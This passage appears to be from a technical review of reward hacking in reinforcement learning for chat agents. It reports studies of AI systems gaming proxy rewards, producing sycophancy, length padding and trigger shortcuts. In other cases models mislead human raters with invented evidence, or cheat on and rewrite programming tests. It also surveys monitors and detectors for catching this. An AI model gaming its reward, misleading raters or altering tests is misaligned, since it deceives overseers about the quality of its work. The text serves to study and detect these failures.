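Here q_t(k) is the share of move k in the current reply, after adding 0.1 to every count to avoid zeros. Another reward measures the variety within a single reply:

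H = −Σ_k q_t(k) · log q_t(k).

Suppose the last reply had one validating sentence and one sentence of advice. A new reply with the same mix earns D = 0, while one with a question and a paraphrase earns about 1.6. Both earn the same H, because each splits its sentences equally between two moves.

The results for the larger model, which had 4 billion parameters, were as follows:

| Reward | Empathy, 1 to 5 | Moves repeated in next turn | Different moves per reply |
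|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.75 | 57% | 4.65 |
| Quality | 4.62 | 67% | 6.58 |
| Quality and change between turns | 4.67 | 42% | 4.67 |
| Quality and variety within a reply | 3.49 | 86% | 8.83 |

Rewarding quality alone increased both empathy and repetition. Adding the reward for change between turns kept the higher empathy score and reduced repetition. The reward for variety within a reply led the agent to pack almost nine of the ten moves into each reply, which made repetition nearly unavoidable, and to talk about itself far more. In the smaller model, rewarding change between turns kept repetition at its starting level of 51 percent rather than reducing it.

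An AI judge gave the empathy scores, and its standards are open to question. It gave human supporters only 2.90. Their replies averaged 21 words, while the agents trained for quality or for change between turns wrote replies of roughly 170 to 205 words. Each test reply also continued a recorded conversation between two people, so no one responded to the agent's replies.

### Simulated users that cheat

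A simulated user that is itself trained by reinforcement learning can also exploit its reward. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator called UserLM-2.0. They based part of its reward on coverage, the share of the user's goals that its messages mentioned, as counted by an AI judge. The simulator can earn full coverage most easily by paraphrasing the whole list of goals at once. In conversations of up to six turns, real users revealed on average 56 percent of their goals in the first message, compared with 70 to 77 percent for two general-purpose models told to act as users. An agent trained with users who reveal so much at the start has little reason to learn to ask questions.

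To prevent this, Gul and colleagues gave the simulator a vaguer description of the task than the judge had. A simulated customer might know only that a parcel is late, for example, while the judge looks for the due date, the delivery address and a request for a refund. Paraphrasing the description then earns little coverage, so the simulator has to develop the request itself. The full reward was

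r = r_quality · (r_coverage + r_naturalness + r_termination).

The quality term is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions word for word, repeats an earlier message or starts talking like the assistant, and 1 otherwise. The termination term rewards ending the conversation only after every goal has come up.

The naturalness term rewarded the simulator for fooling a classifier that tried to tell real users from simulated ones. When the classifier stayed fixed, the simulator earned the maximum within 75 training steps by writing longer messages and fewer of them. The researchers therefore retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. They also tried AI judges in its place. The table shows how many conversations fooled at least one of three separate detectors:

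| Naturalness reward | Conversations that passed as real |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Fixed classifier | 11.3% |
| AI judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| AI judge, comparison with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| Regularly retrained classifier | 71.8% |

Three of the four naturalness rewards made the simulator less natural than using no such reward. Retraining the classifier worked much better, but 68.2 percent of conversations had already passed before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the simulator much better at staying on task, but it also left new traces that a dedicated detector could find. One of the three detectors was trained specifically to recognize the simulator under test, and the average probability it gave to a conversation being real fell from 25.3 to 9.4 percent. Judged on both naturalness and staying on task, 46.2 percent of the simulator's conversations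 were usable, compared with 80.2 percent of real ones.

### Do the gains carry over to people?

An agent can look better with simulated users because they are easier to serve than real people. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) kept an agent based on GPT-5.5 fixed and changed only who played the user in τ-bench, a test in which agents use software tools to help customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with real people and in 82.4 to 84.4 percent with three leading models as users, which cut its failure rate by more than half. With two small general-purpose models as users, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people. Simulators built to behave like people came closer, within 10.3 points of the human figure.

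The gap is not itself exploitation, because the agent had not trained with any of these users. In training, however, the same gap would give an agent full reward for conversations that would have failed with a real person. Real users leave preferences unstated, change their requirements and answer clarifying questions incompletely, and an agent that never encounters this behavior in training gets no reward for handling it.

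Phan and colleagues built a simulator from human conversations, some of which included users' notes on why they had sent each message. The researchers also trained it to show 13 realistic behaviors, such as shifting requirements and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held across eight environments with each of nine simulated users not used in training. The agents had evidently learned more than the quirks of their training simulator. However, simulators built on language models may share faults, so consistent results across nine of them cannot replace a test with people.

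When the 2017 negotiators negotiated with people, their gain from reinforcement learning vanished. Those networks were tiny, and a current model may well learn skills that transfer better. The agent from *RLVER* probably improved in ways that matter to people, since much of its gain remained when the topic changed and the user was more reserved. How much of its 66-point gain would remain with people in distress is unknown. That gain is easier to overestimate than one in customer service, where rules can check whether the agent made the right booking. In emotional support, the only outcome the reward measures is the simulated user's report of feeling better.

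## Why is a reward that passes its tests still exploited?

Before developers train an agent with a reward model, they usually check how often the model agrees with human judgments held out of its training data. A high score shows that the model can rank replies like those in the test. Reinforcement learning then searches for the replies that earn the most reward, and these may be unlike any in the test. In one experiment, a reward with 99.3 percent accuracy led a text generator to produce mostly invalid output. Even a reward model that matched its raters perfectly would reward replies that fool them into approving.

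### Learning from pairs of replies

To build a reward model, developers typically collect pairs of replies to the same message and ask people which is better. They then adjust the model so that it makes those choices probable under the Bradley–Terry formula:

p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻) = σ(rm(x, y⁺) − rm(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the conversation, y⁺ the preferred reply, y⁻ the other reply and rm the model's score. Equal scores give p = 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimizes −log p, so it widens the gap in favor of the preferred reply.

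The formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing a reply. Suppose that in a delivery company's data, every preferred reply locates the parcel and includes the word "kindly", while the rejected replies do neither. A model that scores replies only on the word fits these choices as well as one that scores them on locating the parcel.

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred reply gets the higher score. These pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so a shortcut that works on the training pairs also works on the test. But during reinforcement learning, the replies come from the agent.

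In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on whose replies it is tested on. They used a strong existing reward model in place of human judges to label the replies. A reward model trained only on other models' replies ranked 76.2 percent of pairs of those models' replies correctly, but only 58.7 percent of pairs written by the agent's starting model. A reward model trained on the starting model's replies scored 63.0 and 66.0 percent on the same two tests. A developer who tested on other models' replies would wrongly choose the first reward model. Reward models that were accurate on other models' replies but inaccurate on the agent's own trained agents poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Even the 66.0 percent figure covers only the starting model's replies, and no test set can include replies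 that the agent has yet to produce.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward's scores are. Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of the reward they used as a stand-in for human judgment, without changing their order. The resulting reward was 100 percent accurate, but it improved the agent more slowly than less accurate rewards with wider gaps between scores. With the less accurate rewards, however, true quality leveled off sooner and could fall if training went on long enough.

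Benchmark scores are therefore weak guides to how well a trained agent will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained agent's performance. Among top reward models, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between results after training and scores on RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models scored well and were good at picking the best of several finished replies, but lagged in reinforcement learning. These models were built on a different language model from the agent's or had been trained on different prompts. Accuracy can also depend on the exact wording of the test. *reWordBench* (2025) found that changes to the test inputs caused large drops in accuracy, often to below chance when the changes were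 more adversarial.

### Three flaws in the data

In their work on reward gaming, Pang and colleagues trace high rewards for bad text to three kinds of flaw in the data behind the reward:

- Systematic labeling errors. People who rate negotiators' messages might carelessly mark every long paragraph as effective. The reward model then gives high scores to long paragraphs, even nonsensical ones.
- Features that happen to accompany quality. If a delivery company's most capable staff all sign off with "kind regards", the phrase will predict good ratings although every rating is fair. The farewells that predicted hearts for Meta's chatbot are a real example.
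- Kinds of reply that the data never covered. If nobody ever rated a message that repeats "sorry" forty times, the reward model's score for one is a guess, and the guess may be high.

The 2017 negotiating agents, which Pang and colleagues cite to illustrate missing coverage, are an imperfect example because their reward ignored wording altogether. A learned reward does score wording, but may score it badly.

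### Five hundred wrong labels

It is hard to plant a single flaw in real conversations and follow its effects. Pang and colleagues therefore used Sudoku, a puzzle in which no row, column or three-by-three box of a nine-by-nine grid may repeat a number. A program can check every answer. They proceeded as follows:

1. They assembled a million grids and labeled half of them valid and half invalid. Among the grids labeled valid, 500 were in fact invalid, which is 0.05 percent of all the examples. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did.
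2. They trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a grid is valid. On held-out grids, it was right 99.3 percent of the time.
3. As a comparison, they trained a generator only to imitate the grids labeled valid. It received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and wrote the rest. It succeeded 74.7 percent of the time.
4. They trained a generator by reinforcement learning, starting from an imitation model. The reward was the classifier's probability, with a KL penalty.

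The average reward rose above 0.8, which should have meant that over 80 percent of the grids were valid, but fewer than 15 percent were. About 85 percent of the outputs ended in 7, while only 0.1 percent of the grids labeled valid did.

The accuracy test could not have revealed the problem. About 25 of the 50,000 held-out grids would have had the same wrong label, so the classifier was marked correct for calling them valid. Even with correct labels, 25 mistakes would have lowered its accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. When the researchers sampled 1,000 complete but invalid grids ending in 7, the classifier classified all of them as valid.

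Reinforcement learning amplified the flaw because the generator was trained on its own outputs. Whenever a grid happened to end in 7, it earned a high reward, and the update made that ending more common in the next batch. Writing a 7 in the last cell was easier than getting every cell right, and once the 7 secured the reward, training put little pressure on the generator to keep the other cells correct.

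A rare flaw can spread fast under the formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy. Suppose 0.1 percent of an agent's replies have a flaw that earns extra reward d, and β is the strength of training. The share of flawed replies rises to about 13 percent when βd = 5 and to 96 percent when βd = 10.

Pang and colleagues ran similar experiments for the other two flaws:

| Flaw in the data | Accuracy on held-out grids | Scores for invalid grids that exploit it | Valid outputs during training |
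|---|---|---|---|
| 500 wrong labels, all on grids ending in 7 | 99.3% | 1,000 of 1,000 judged valid | under 15% |
| Almost every invalid grid repeats a number in its last row | 99.9% | 0.983 on average, if the last row has no repeats | about 7%, early in training |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | 659 of 1,000 judged valid, if they end in another number | under 10% |

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how common it is. To bring out the effect, the researchers chose the KL penalty strength that gave the highest reward. Real preference data also rarely contains a shortcut as clean as the final 7.

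However, they found the same pattern in real text. Expert annotators had marked errors in Chinese-to-English translations, and 98.3 percent of the ellipses ("...") were free of error. A translation model rewarded for error-free words began putting ellipses in more than three-quarters of its translations. On a standard measure of overlap with human translations, it scored no higher than 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained by imitation alone. Banning ellipses would not have prevented the problem in another run, where the model overused the word "conduct" and wrote that people had been able to "conduct attention".

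### From a mild preference to long replies

The best-documented shortcut in conversation is writing longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are weak by current standards, on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, the Stack Exchange set uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations with automatically generated labels.

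| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer reply was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins against starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
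| Wins against starting model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues sorted replies into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band before and after training. On WebGPT, rewards barely rose within bands, so almost all the increase in reward came from writing longer replies.

The labels favored longer replies only slightly, but the reward models relied heavily on length. Throughout training, the models gave similar scores to the two replies in most pairs. In the few pairs they learned to judge confidently, people had mostly preferred the longer reply. In the pairs they got most confidently wrong, people had mostly preferred the shorter one.

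A more faithful reward model would not have fully solved the problem. If people choose the longer reply 55.7 percent of the time and nothing else distinguishes the two, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the longer one a reward about 0.23 higher. The agent gets this extra reward each time it writes more, so training pushes it to write more in every reply, even though raters only slightly prefer longer ones.

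The last row of the table comes from agents whose reward measured only how close a reply came to a target length. AI judges preferred these agents to the starting model about as often as they preferred agents trained with the learned reward. Any preference the judges had for length does not fully explain this result. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight replies from the starting model produced longer text than the length reward did, yet won only 48 and 52 percent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the agent had to add description to reach the target.

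### What reward models memorize

The more recent study by Verhoeven and colleagues covered many possible shortcuts at once. It used two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, in which people chatted with language models and judged the replies. In PRISM, about 1,400 people scored replies from 21 models, which gave 57,900 pairs of replies. From Community Alignment, the researchers took 137,000 pairs in which about 770 people chose among replies from a single model.

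Each pair appeared in 20 of the 25 samples on which they trained their 1-billion-parameter reward model and was missing from the other five, so they could compute

memorization = average p when the pair was in training − average p when it was not,

where p is the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's actual choice. If p is 0.9 with the pair in training and 0.4 without it, memorization is 0.5. A high value means that the model learned this particular choice but would have got it wrong from the rest of the data.

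The researchers then trained a small network to predict how well the reward model would perform on a pair of replies, based on how the two replies differed on the 84 features they had measured. The table shows the average size of the effect that several groups of features had on performance with unseen pairs. The values are mainly useful for comparison within a column.

| Feature group | PRISM | Community Alignment |
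|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the reply | 0.44 | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal, disclaimers and similar behavior | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |

On unseen pairs, the reward models favored longer and more complex replies, even where this was inappropriate. In PRISM, the pairs with the highest memorization were typically ones where the person had preferred a brief reply, sometimes a single word. The reward models also readily recognized a preference for a compliant reply but had to memorize cases where people preferred a refusal.

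Model identity mattered most in PRISM, although the reward models never received the names of the models that wrote the replies and could recognize them only by style. When someone preferred a reply from a generally unpopular model, the reward models did much worse unless that pair had been in their training data. An agent could presumably exploit this by imitating a popular model's style.

Politeness had a small effect. In Community Alignment, the reward models judged pairs more accurately when the preferred reply was the politer one, and this advantage was larger on unseen pairs. Length showed the same pattern, but the politeness group's overall effect was about a third as large as that of length in Community Alignment and about a seventh as large in PRISM. These figures do not show that politeness is safe to leave unchecked, because chat models are usually polite and the two replies in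 a pair probably differed little in politeness. The data would also contain few extremely polite replies, such as one with five thank-yous.

The study's reward models agreed with people on only 63 percent of held-out pairs in PRISM and 69 percent in Community Alignment, though a version with 3 billion parameters led to the same conclusions. The reported effects are associations and may not be causal, and the researchers did not train an agent to see which shortcuts it would exploit.

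### When the raters are wrong

Some of these flaws arise because the reward model departs from its raters' judgment. The 500 wrong Sudoku labels are different: the classifier reproduced them faithfully, and the labels themselves were the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that make the distinction clear:

- R* is what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer. Experts without a time limit can usually establish it, but at great cost.
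- R_human is the verdict of ordinary raters, who have limited time.
- R_train is the automatic reward that imitates those raters.

Reward model error is the gap between R_train and R_human. Rater error is the gap between R_human and R*.

Suppose two replies both locate a customer's parcel, but one adds three sentences of apology. If raters choose the longer reply 60 percent of the time, an accurate reward model scores it about 0.4 higher, and the agent learns to add apologies. More labels from the same raters would confirm the preference. The added apologies are exploitation if they leave customers no better off, which the reward model's accuracy does not measure.

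Wen and colleagues tested whether models can learn through training to exploit real raters. Models based on Llama 2 answered two-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for their answers. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Other models wrote programs, which raters had ten minutes to check. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from a model before or after reinforcement learning.

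For the questions, the researchers tried a reward model trained on human evaluations of similar arguments and another trained on votes from the public ranking Arena. The programming reward required a program to pass two simple tests. In all three cases, approval rose but correctness barely improved:

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
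| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

When models were trained with the specific reward, raters did worse than chance at judging their answers. The raters had not become careless, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained models had become better at supporting wrong answers with invented or selectively quoted evidence, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all the tests that raters wrote.

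The programming experiment comes closest to isolating rater error. Wen and colleagues designed its reward after watching how people checked programs, mostly by writing a few simple tests. The reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated the raters well, and the trained model exploited the weaknesses that the reward and the raters shared. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

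These were 7-billion-parameter models doing tasks with definite answers, so the figures do not carry over directly to current dialogue agents. But more recent evidence suggests that raters' preferences also shape rewards for conversation. Shapira and colleagues traced the reward for sycophancy to people's comparisons of replies. In PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models and users ranked the 21 chat models in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. The reward models' higher scores for certain styles thus partly reflected what users liked. These preferences were not necessarily mistaken, unlike approval of a wrong answer, because the popular models may have been better.

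Developers can tell the two errors apart by asking people to judge the trained agent's replies. The small AI judge rewarded long, effusive predictions, but people comparing those predictions with real lines never preferred them, so this was a reward model error. Wen and colleagues' raters, by contrast, approved of the trained models' outputs, and only a comparison with the correct answers exposed the problem. Wen and colleagues warn that the same tricks can mislead developers who check an agent by reading a few transcripts.

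## How can exploitation be detected during training?

An exploited reward rises during training just as a sound one does, so developers need other evidence to tell them apart. They can compare the reward with a second measure of quality, count phrases in the agent's replies, or test how much an added phrase raises the reward. Counting phrases may require few messages. About 620 from each version would have revealed the extra farewells of Meta's heart-trained chatbot, while detecting its extra hearts took about 230,000. With newer methods, researchers look for signs of exploitation inside the reward model or the agent, but they have developed many of these methods on coding tasks or on faults other than excessive politeness.

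### Comparing the reward with a second measure

The most direct check uses a quality measure that is kept out of training. Developers save copies of the agent, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, give each one the same prompts, and score its replies with both the proxy reward and the second measure. If the reward keeps rising while the second measure falls, they can return to the checkpoint where the two began to diverge. For example, the reward for Baldo and colleagues' counseling agent kept rising after its MindEval score had peaked.

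Fresh human ratings make a good second measure but cost a lot. Suppose raters compare each checkpoint with the starting model, and one checkpoint wins 45 percent of the time. Developers need about 780 comparisons to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a decline this small, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Checking ten checkpoints would take about 7,800.

A strong AI judge is a cheaper way to detect exploitation. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained agents about the size of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini rate their helpfulness from 1 to 10. The study compared replies to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and labeled a change as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose while Claude's rating fell. In 3 of 12 training settings, such changes occurred on individual prompts but did not show up in the averages.

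Results for single prompts are noisy, however. In the most aggressive setting, which had no KL penalty, both scores changed in 120 of 256 cases:

| | Claude's rating rose | Claude's rating fell |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward rose | 26 | 37 |
| Proxy reward fell | 30 | 27 |

If the two scores had moved at random, each cell would contain about 30 cases, so many of the 37 changes labeled reward hacking could be due to chance. Developers who want to find the prompts where exploitation occurs should therefore sample several replies to each prompt.

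A second measure can share the reward's faults. OpenAI's user trial failed to stop the sycophantic GPT-4o update because users' approval had also shaped the training. A sound measure may also become less reliable during training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training against an AI monitor sometimes weakened a deception detector that the training had not used.

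### Counting phrases

Developers can also count features of each checkpoint's replies, such as polite phrases, question marks, length and repeated words. Jaques and colleagues did this with lists of phrases. Counting takes almost no compute, but someone has to guess which features to count.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an exploit that was hard to predict. After the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent, though no test score had dropped. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after the habit had grown with GPT-5.4.

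ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins came from a reward for a playful, user-selectable "Nerdy" personality. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of other replies. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. A developer who counts phrases only in the setting where the reward applies would miss this spread. By the time OpenAI traced the problem to the reward, GPT-5.5 was already in training and also overused goblins.

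### How many messages does it take?

Suppose developers compare two versions of an agent, and a phrase appears in a share p₁ of one version's messages and p₂ of the other's. The number of messages they need from each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The figures from Meta's experiment with hearts give these results:

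| Change | Messages needed per version |
|---|---|
| "Bye" rises from 0.72% to 2.8% | 620 |
| "Bye" rises from 0.72% to 2.0% | 1,280 |
| Hearts rise by 28%, from 0.1% | 228,000 |
| Hearts rise by 9.7%, from 0.1% | 1.7 million |

The rise in farewells is easier to detect than the rise in hearts because farewells nearly quadrupled from a higher starting rate. Developers can also count farewells in replies to stored prompts before any user sees the new version, whereas counting hearts requires a live test. A rise in hearts would not have caused concern anyway, because it was the intended result.

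The formula treats messages as independent, as Han and colleagues did when they analyzed the hearts. Messages from the same conversation are not independent, since an agent that says goodbye once may do so in every later reply. Sampling only one message from each conversation avoids this problem.

Tracking many phrases requires a stricter test. If each of 200 phrases has a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, about ten would trigger one by chance. Dividing the risk for each phrase by 200 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5 percent, and it raises the number of messages needed to detect the larger rise in "bye" only from 620 to about 1,600. A developer can therefore track a long list of phrases, which is more likely to include one that the agent learns to exploit.

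### Adding a phrase to a fixed answer

Counting shows which phrases are spreading, but not whether the reward is responsible. An insertion test checks the reward directly. Take a fixed answer y to a message x, such as "I traced your parcel. It is at the Leeds depot." Put "Thank you so much for reaching out!" in front of it, and compute

Δ(x) = rm(x, opener + y) − rm(x, y),

where rm is the reward model's score. The average of Δ over a few hundred varied conversations estimates what the opener is worth.

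*SteerRM* (2026) uses the same kind of difference to compare plain-text answers with answers that have the same content plus formatting such as headings and bold type. The paper suggests extending the method to politeness.

Suppose the reward model scores replies 0.4 higher on average when they include the opener. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicts that people would choose the version with the opener 60 percent of the time. The formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy can estimate how training would change the opener's frequency. If the starting model uses the opener in 5 percent of replies and the strength of training β is 5, the share rises to about 28 percent.

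The test needs no raters, and developers can run it before training begins. However, its results depend on the wording and on where a phrase is inserted. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that "please" sounded polite in mid-sentence but not at the start of a request, so testing a single insertion could mislead. An inserted phrase may also sound unnatural. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a language model instead wrote both versions, with instructions to keep helpfulness, safety and length the same but to use the word "AI" frequently in one of them. This produces more natural text but may accidentally change other features.

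OpenAI found the reward behind the goblins by comparing replies that the model had written for the same task during training, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward tended to score the replies with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI examined. This comparison uses natural text, with no words inserted, but the replies with these words may also differ in other ways, such as being more playful throughout.

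Developers still have to guess what to insert. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the guessing by proposing explanations for a reward model's scores and testing them with rewritten replies. It identified six possible exploits from 50 pairs of replies scored by one reward model. The agent may also find an exploit that is absent from all the replies written before training. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes Evaluator Stress Tests, a method that makes controlled changes to the agent's own replies during training.

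### A reward model with a bottleneck

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed a detector that does not need a list of phrases. It relies on a special reward model, InfoRM, which compresses each conversation and reply into a short list of numbers, 128 or 256 of them, before scoring it. In its ideal form, training maximizes

I(S; Y) − β·I(X; S | Y).

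Here X is the text, S is the compressed list, and Y records which reply people preferred. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favors a list that predicts people's choices. The second penalizes any other information the list contains about the text, and β sets the size of the penalty.

These quantities are too hard to compute exactly, so Miao and colleagues maximize an approximation. An encoder network reads the text x and produces an average μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for each number in the list. It then adds random noise ε:

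s = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε.

A second network, g, turns the list into a reward. For a preferred reply with list s⁺ and a rejected one with list s⁻, training maximizes

log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) − β·(KL⁺ + KL⁻),

where the σ at the start of the expression is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. Each KL term measures how far the numbers for one reply depart from pure noise with average 0 and spread 1. This is the same kind of divergence as in the KL penalty, but it applies to the reward model's internal numbers and not to the agent's choice of words.

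A number that is pure noise carries no information and adds no penalty. A number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a divergence of about 2.3, which is multiplied by β. With β = 0.1, the value that worked best, the penalty is about 0.23. The encoder therefore keeps a detail only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

This should remove details that matter little to raters' choices. Agents trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter replies than agents trained with an ordinary reward model. But the bottleneck cannot separate a good reason for a preference from a shortcut that predicts it equally well. The presence of a word such as "kindly" may even take less information to encode than whether the reply located the parcel. *Alignment Tampering* reports that InfoRM and two other reward models designed to be robust still gave biased replies higher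 average rewards than unbiased ones.

### Exploiting replies as outliers

Miao and colleagues found that exploiting replies tend to have unusual lists of numbers. They measured how far a reply's list s lies from those of the starting model's replies with the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √[(s − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (s − m)].

Here m is the average of the lists for the starting model's replies, and C, the covariance matrix, records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The distance gives more weight to a deviation in a number that is usually stable. Suppose one number normally varies by 1 and another by 0.1, independently of each other. A reply that differs from the average by 0.5 in both has a distance of about 5, almost entirely because of the second number. Its straight-line distance would be 0.7. In the experiments, straight-line distance failed to separate exploiting replies from normal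 ones.

The warning indicator, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), takes four steps:

1. Collect replies from the starting model and the current agent, and compute InfoRM's list for each.
2. Calculate m and C from the starting model's replies.
3. Compute D² for each of the agent's replies, and the probability p that an ordinary reply would have a value at least as large. This assumes that the starting model's lists roughly follow a bell-shaped distribution.
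4. Report the share of the agent's replies with p below 0.01.

With 128 numbers, D² averages 128 for ordinary replies and exceeds about 168 for only 1 percent of them, so an unchanged agent should have a MOP of about 1 percent.

The researchers tested the indicator, MOP, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. During training with an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4, used as a judge, also rated the agents' replies as worse late in training. In tests with Llama 2, stopping training when MOP indicated a problem produced a better agent than training to the end, with or without a KL penalty.

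GPT-4 also labeled which replies exploited the reward, and most of these were clear outliers across 15 datasets. But GPT-4's instructions covered only severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question, so the results don't show whether the indicator would catch excessive politeness or flattery. It might also miss farewells, because "Have a wonderful day!" is an ordinary reply, and the problem with Meta's chatbot was how often and when it said goodbye. InfoRM takes the conversation as input, so a misplaced farewell might stand out as unusual, but only if InfoRM's compressed list retains that information.

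The method also requires training a separate reward model, since outliers in an ordinary one did not reliably indicate exploitation. Once that model is trained, the calculation takes little compute.

### InfoRM as a remedy

Miao and colleagues also used InfoRM to prevent exploitation, both as the reward itself and with an added penalty for distance:

reward = rm(x) − γ·D(x).

The weight γ controls how strongly the penalty discourages unusual replies. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred agents based on Qwen2.5-7B to their opponents. The remaining comparisons were ties.

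| Agent's reward | Opponent's reward | Helpfulness prompts, wins–losses | Safety prompts, wins–losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Ordinary | 71.1%–13.4% | 69.7%–5.9% |
| InfoRM | Ordinary with KL penalty | 62.1%–14.7% | 29.7%–37.8% |
| InfoRM with distance penalty | Ordinary with KL penalty | 64.8%–11.3% | 33.9%–27.1% |
| InfoRM with distance penalty | InfoRM with KL penalty | 51.2%–17.0% | 31.6%–27.5% |

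InfoRM easily beat an ordinary reward without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the ordinary reward did better on safety prompts, where InfoRM still allowed some exploitation. Adding the distance penalty narrowly reversed that result.

InfoRM and the ordinary reward model were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs from the helpfulness data (74.4 and 74.7 percent), so an accuracy test would not have predicted the difference between the agents.

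Agents trained with the distance penalty had low MOP. This is weak evidence that they exploited the proxy reward less, because training had directly discouraged the distances MOP is based on. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence, but no human ratings confirm them.

### Reading the agent's internal state

Other detectors examine the agent itself. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on programming tasks. Many tasks had deliberately wrong tests that the model could pass only by cheating, and it cheated successfully in 42 transcripts.

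The researchers compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, in sentences where it moved toward cheating and sentences where it declined to cheat. The difference gave them a direction v. For each new piece of text t with activations h_t, the product

p_t = vᵀh_t

gives a running score for cheating. The score often fluctuated sharply just before the model cheated, which suggests that a monitor should look for sudden peaks as well as a high average.

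Meek and colleagues also used such directions to steer the model away from cheating, and report that this carried over from programming to tasks in ordinary language. This is encouraging, but steering changes behavior rather than detecting exploitation, and detection may be harder in conversation. A programming model often reasons about cheating before it cheats, and the cheating is easy to identify. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), for example, the model rewrites the tests that are supposed to check its work. A chatbot that thanks people too often may never make such a decision, because training has only made the phrase more probable. Its activations might look the same as when its thanks are sincere and appropriate.

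*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its detector on two versions of a model, one trained on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. Such a detector may recognize a model that has learned to exploit rewards in general but miss one that has gradually come to overuse a single phrase.

Some work is closer to conversation because it uses reward models trained on human preferences:

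- *IR³* (2026) breaks the learned reward into interpretable features and identifies exploiting replies with over 90 percent precision, meaning that more than nine in ten of the replies it flags are exploits.
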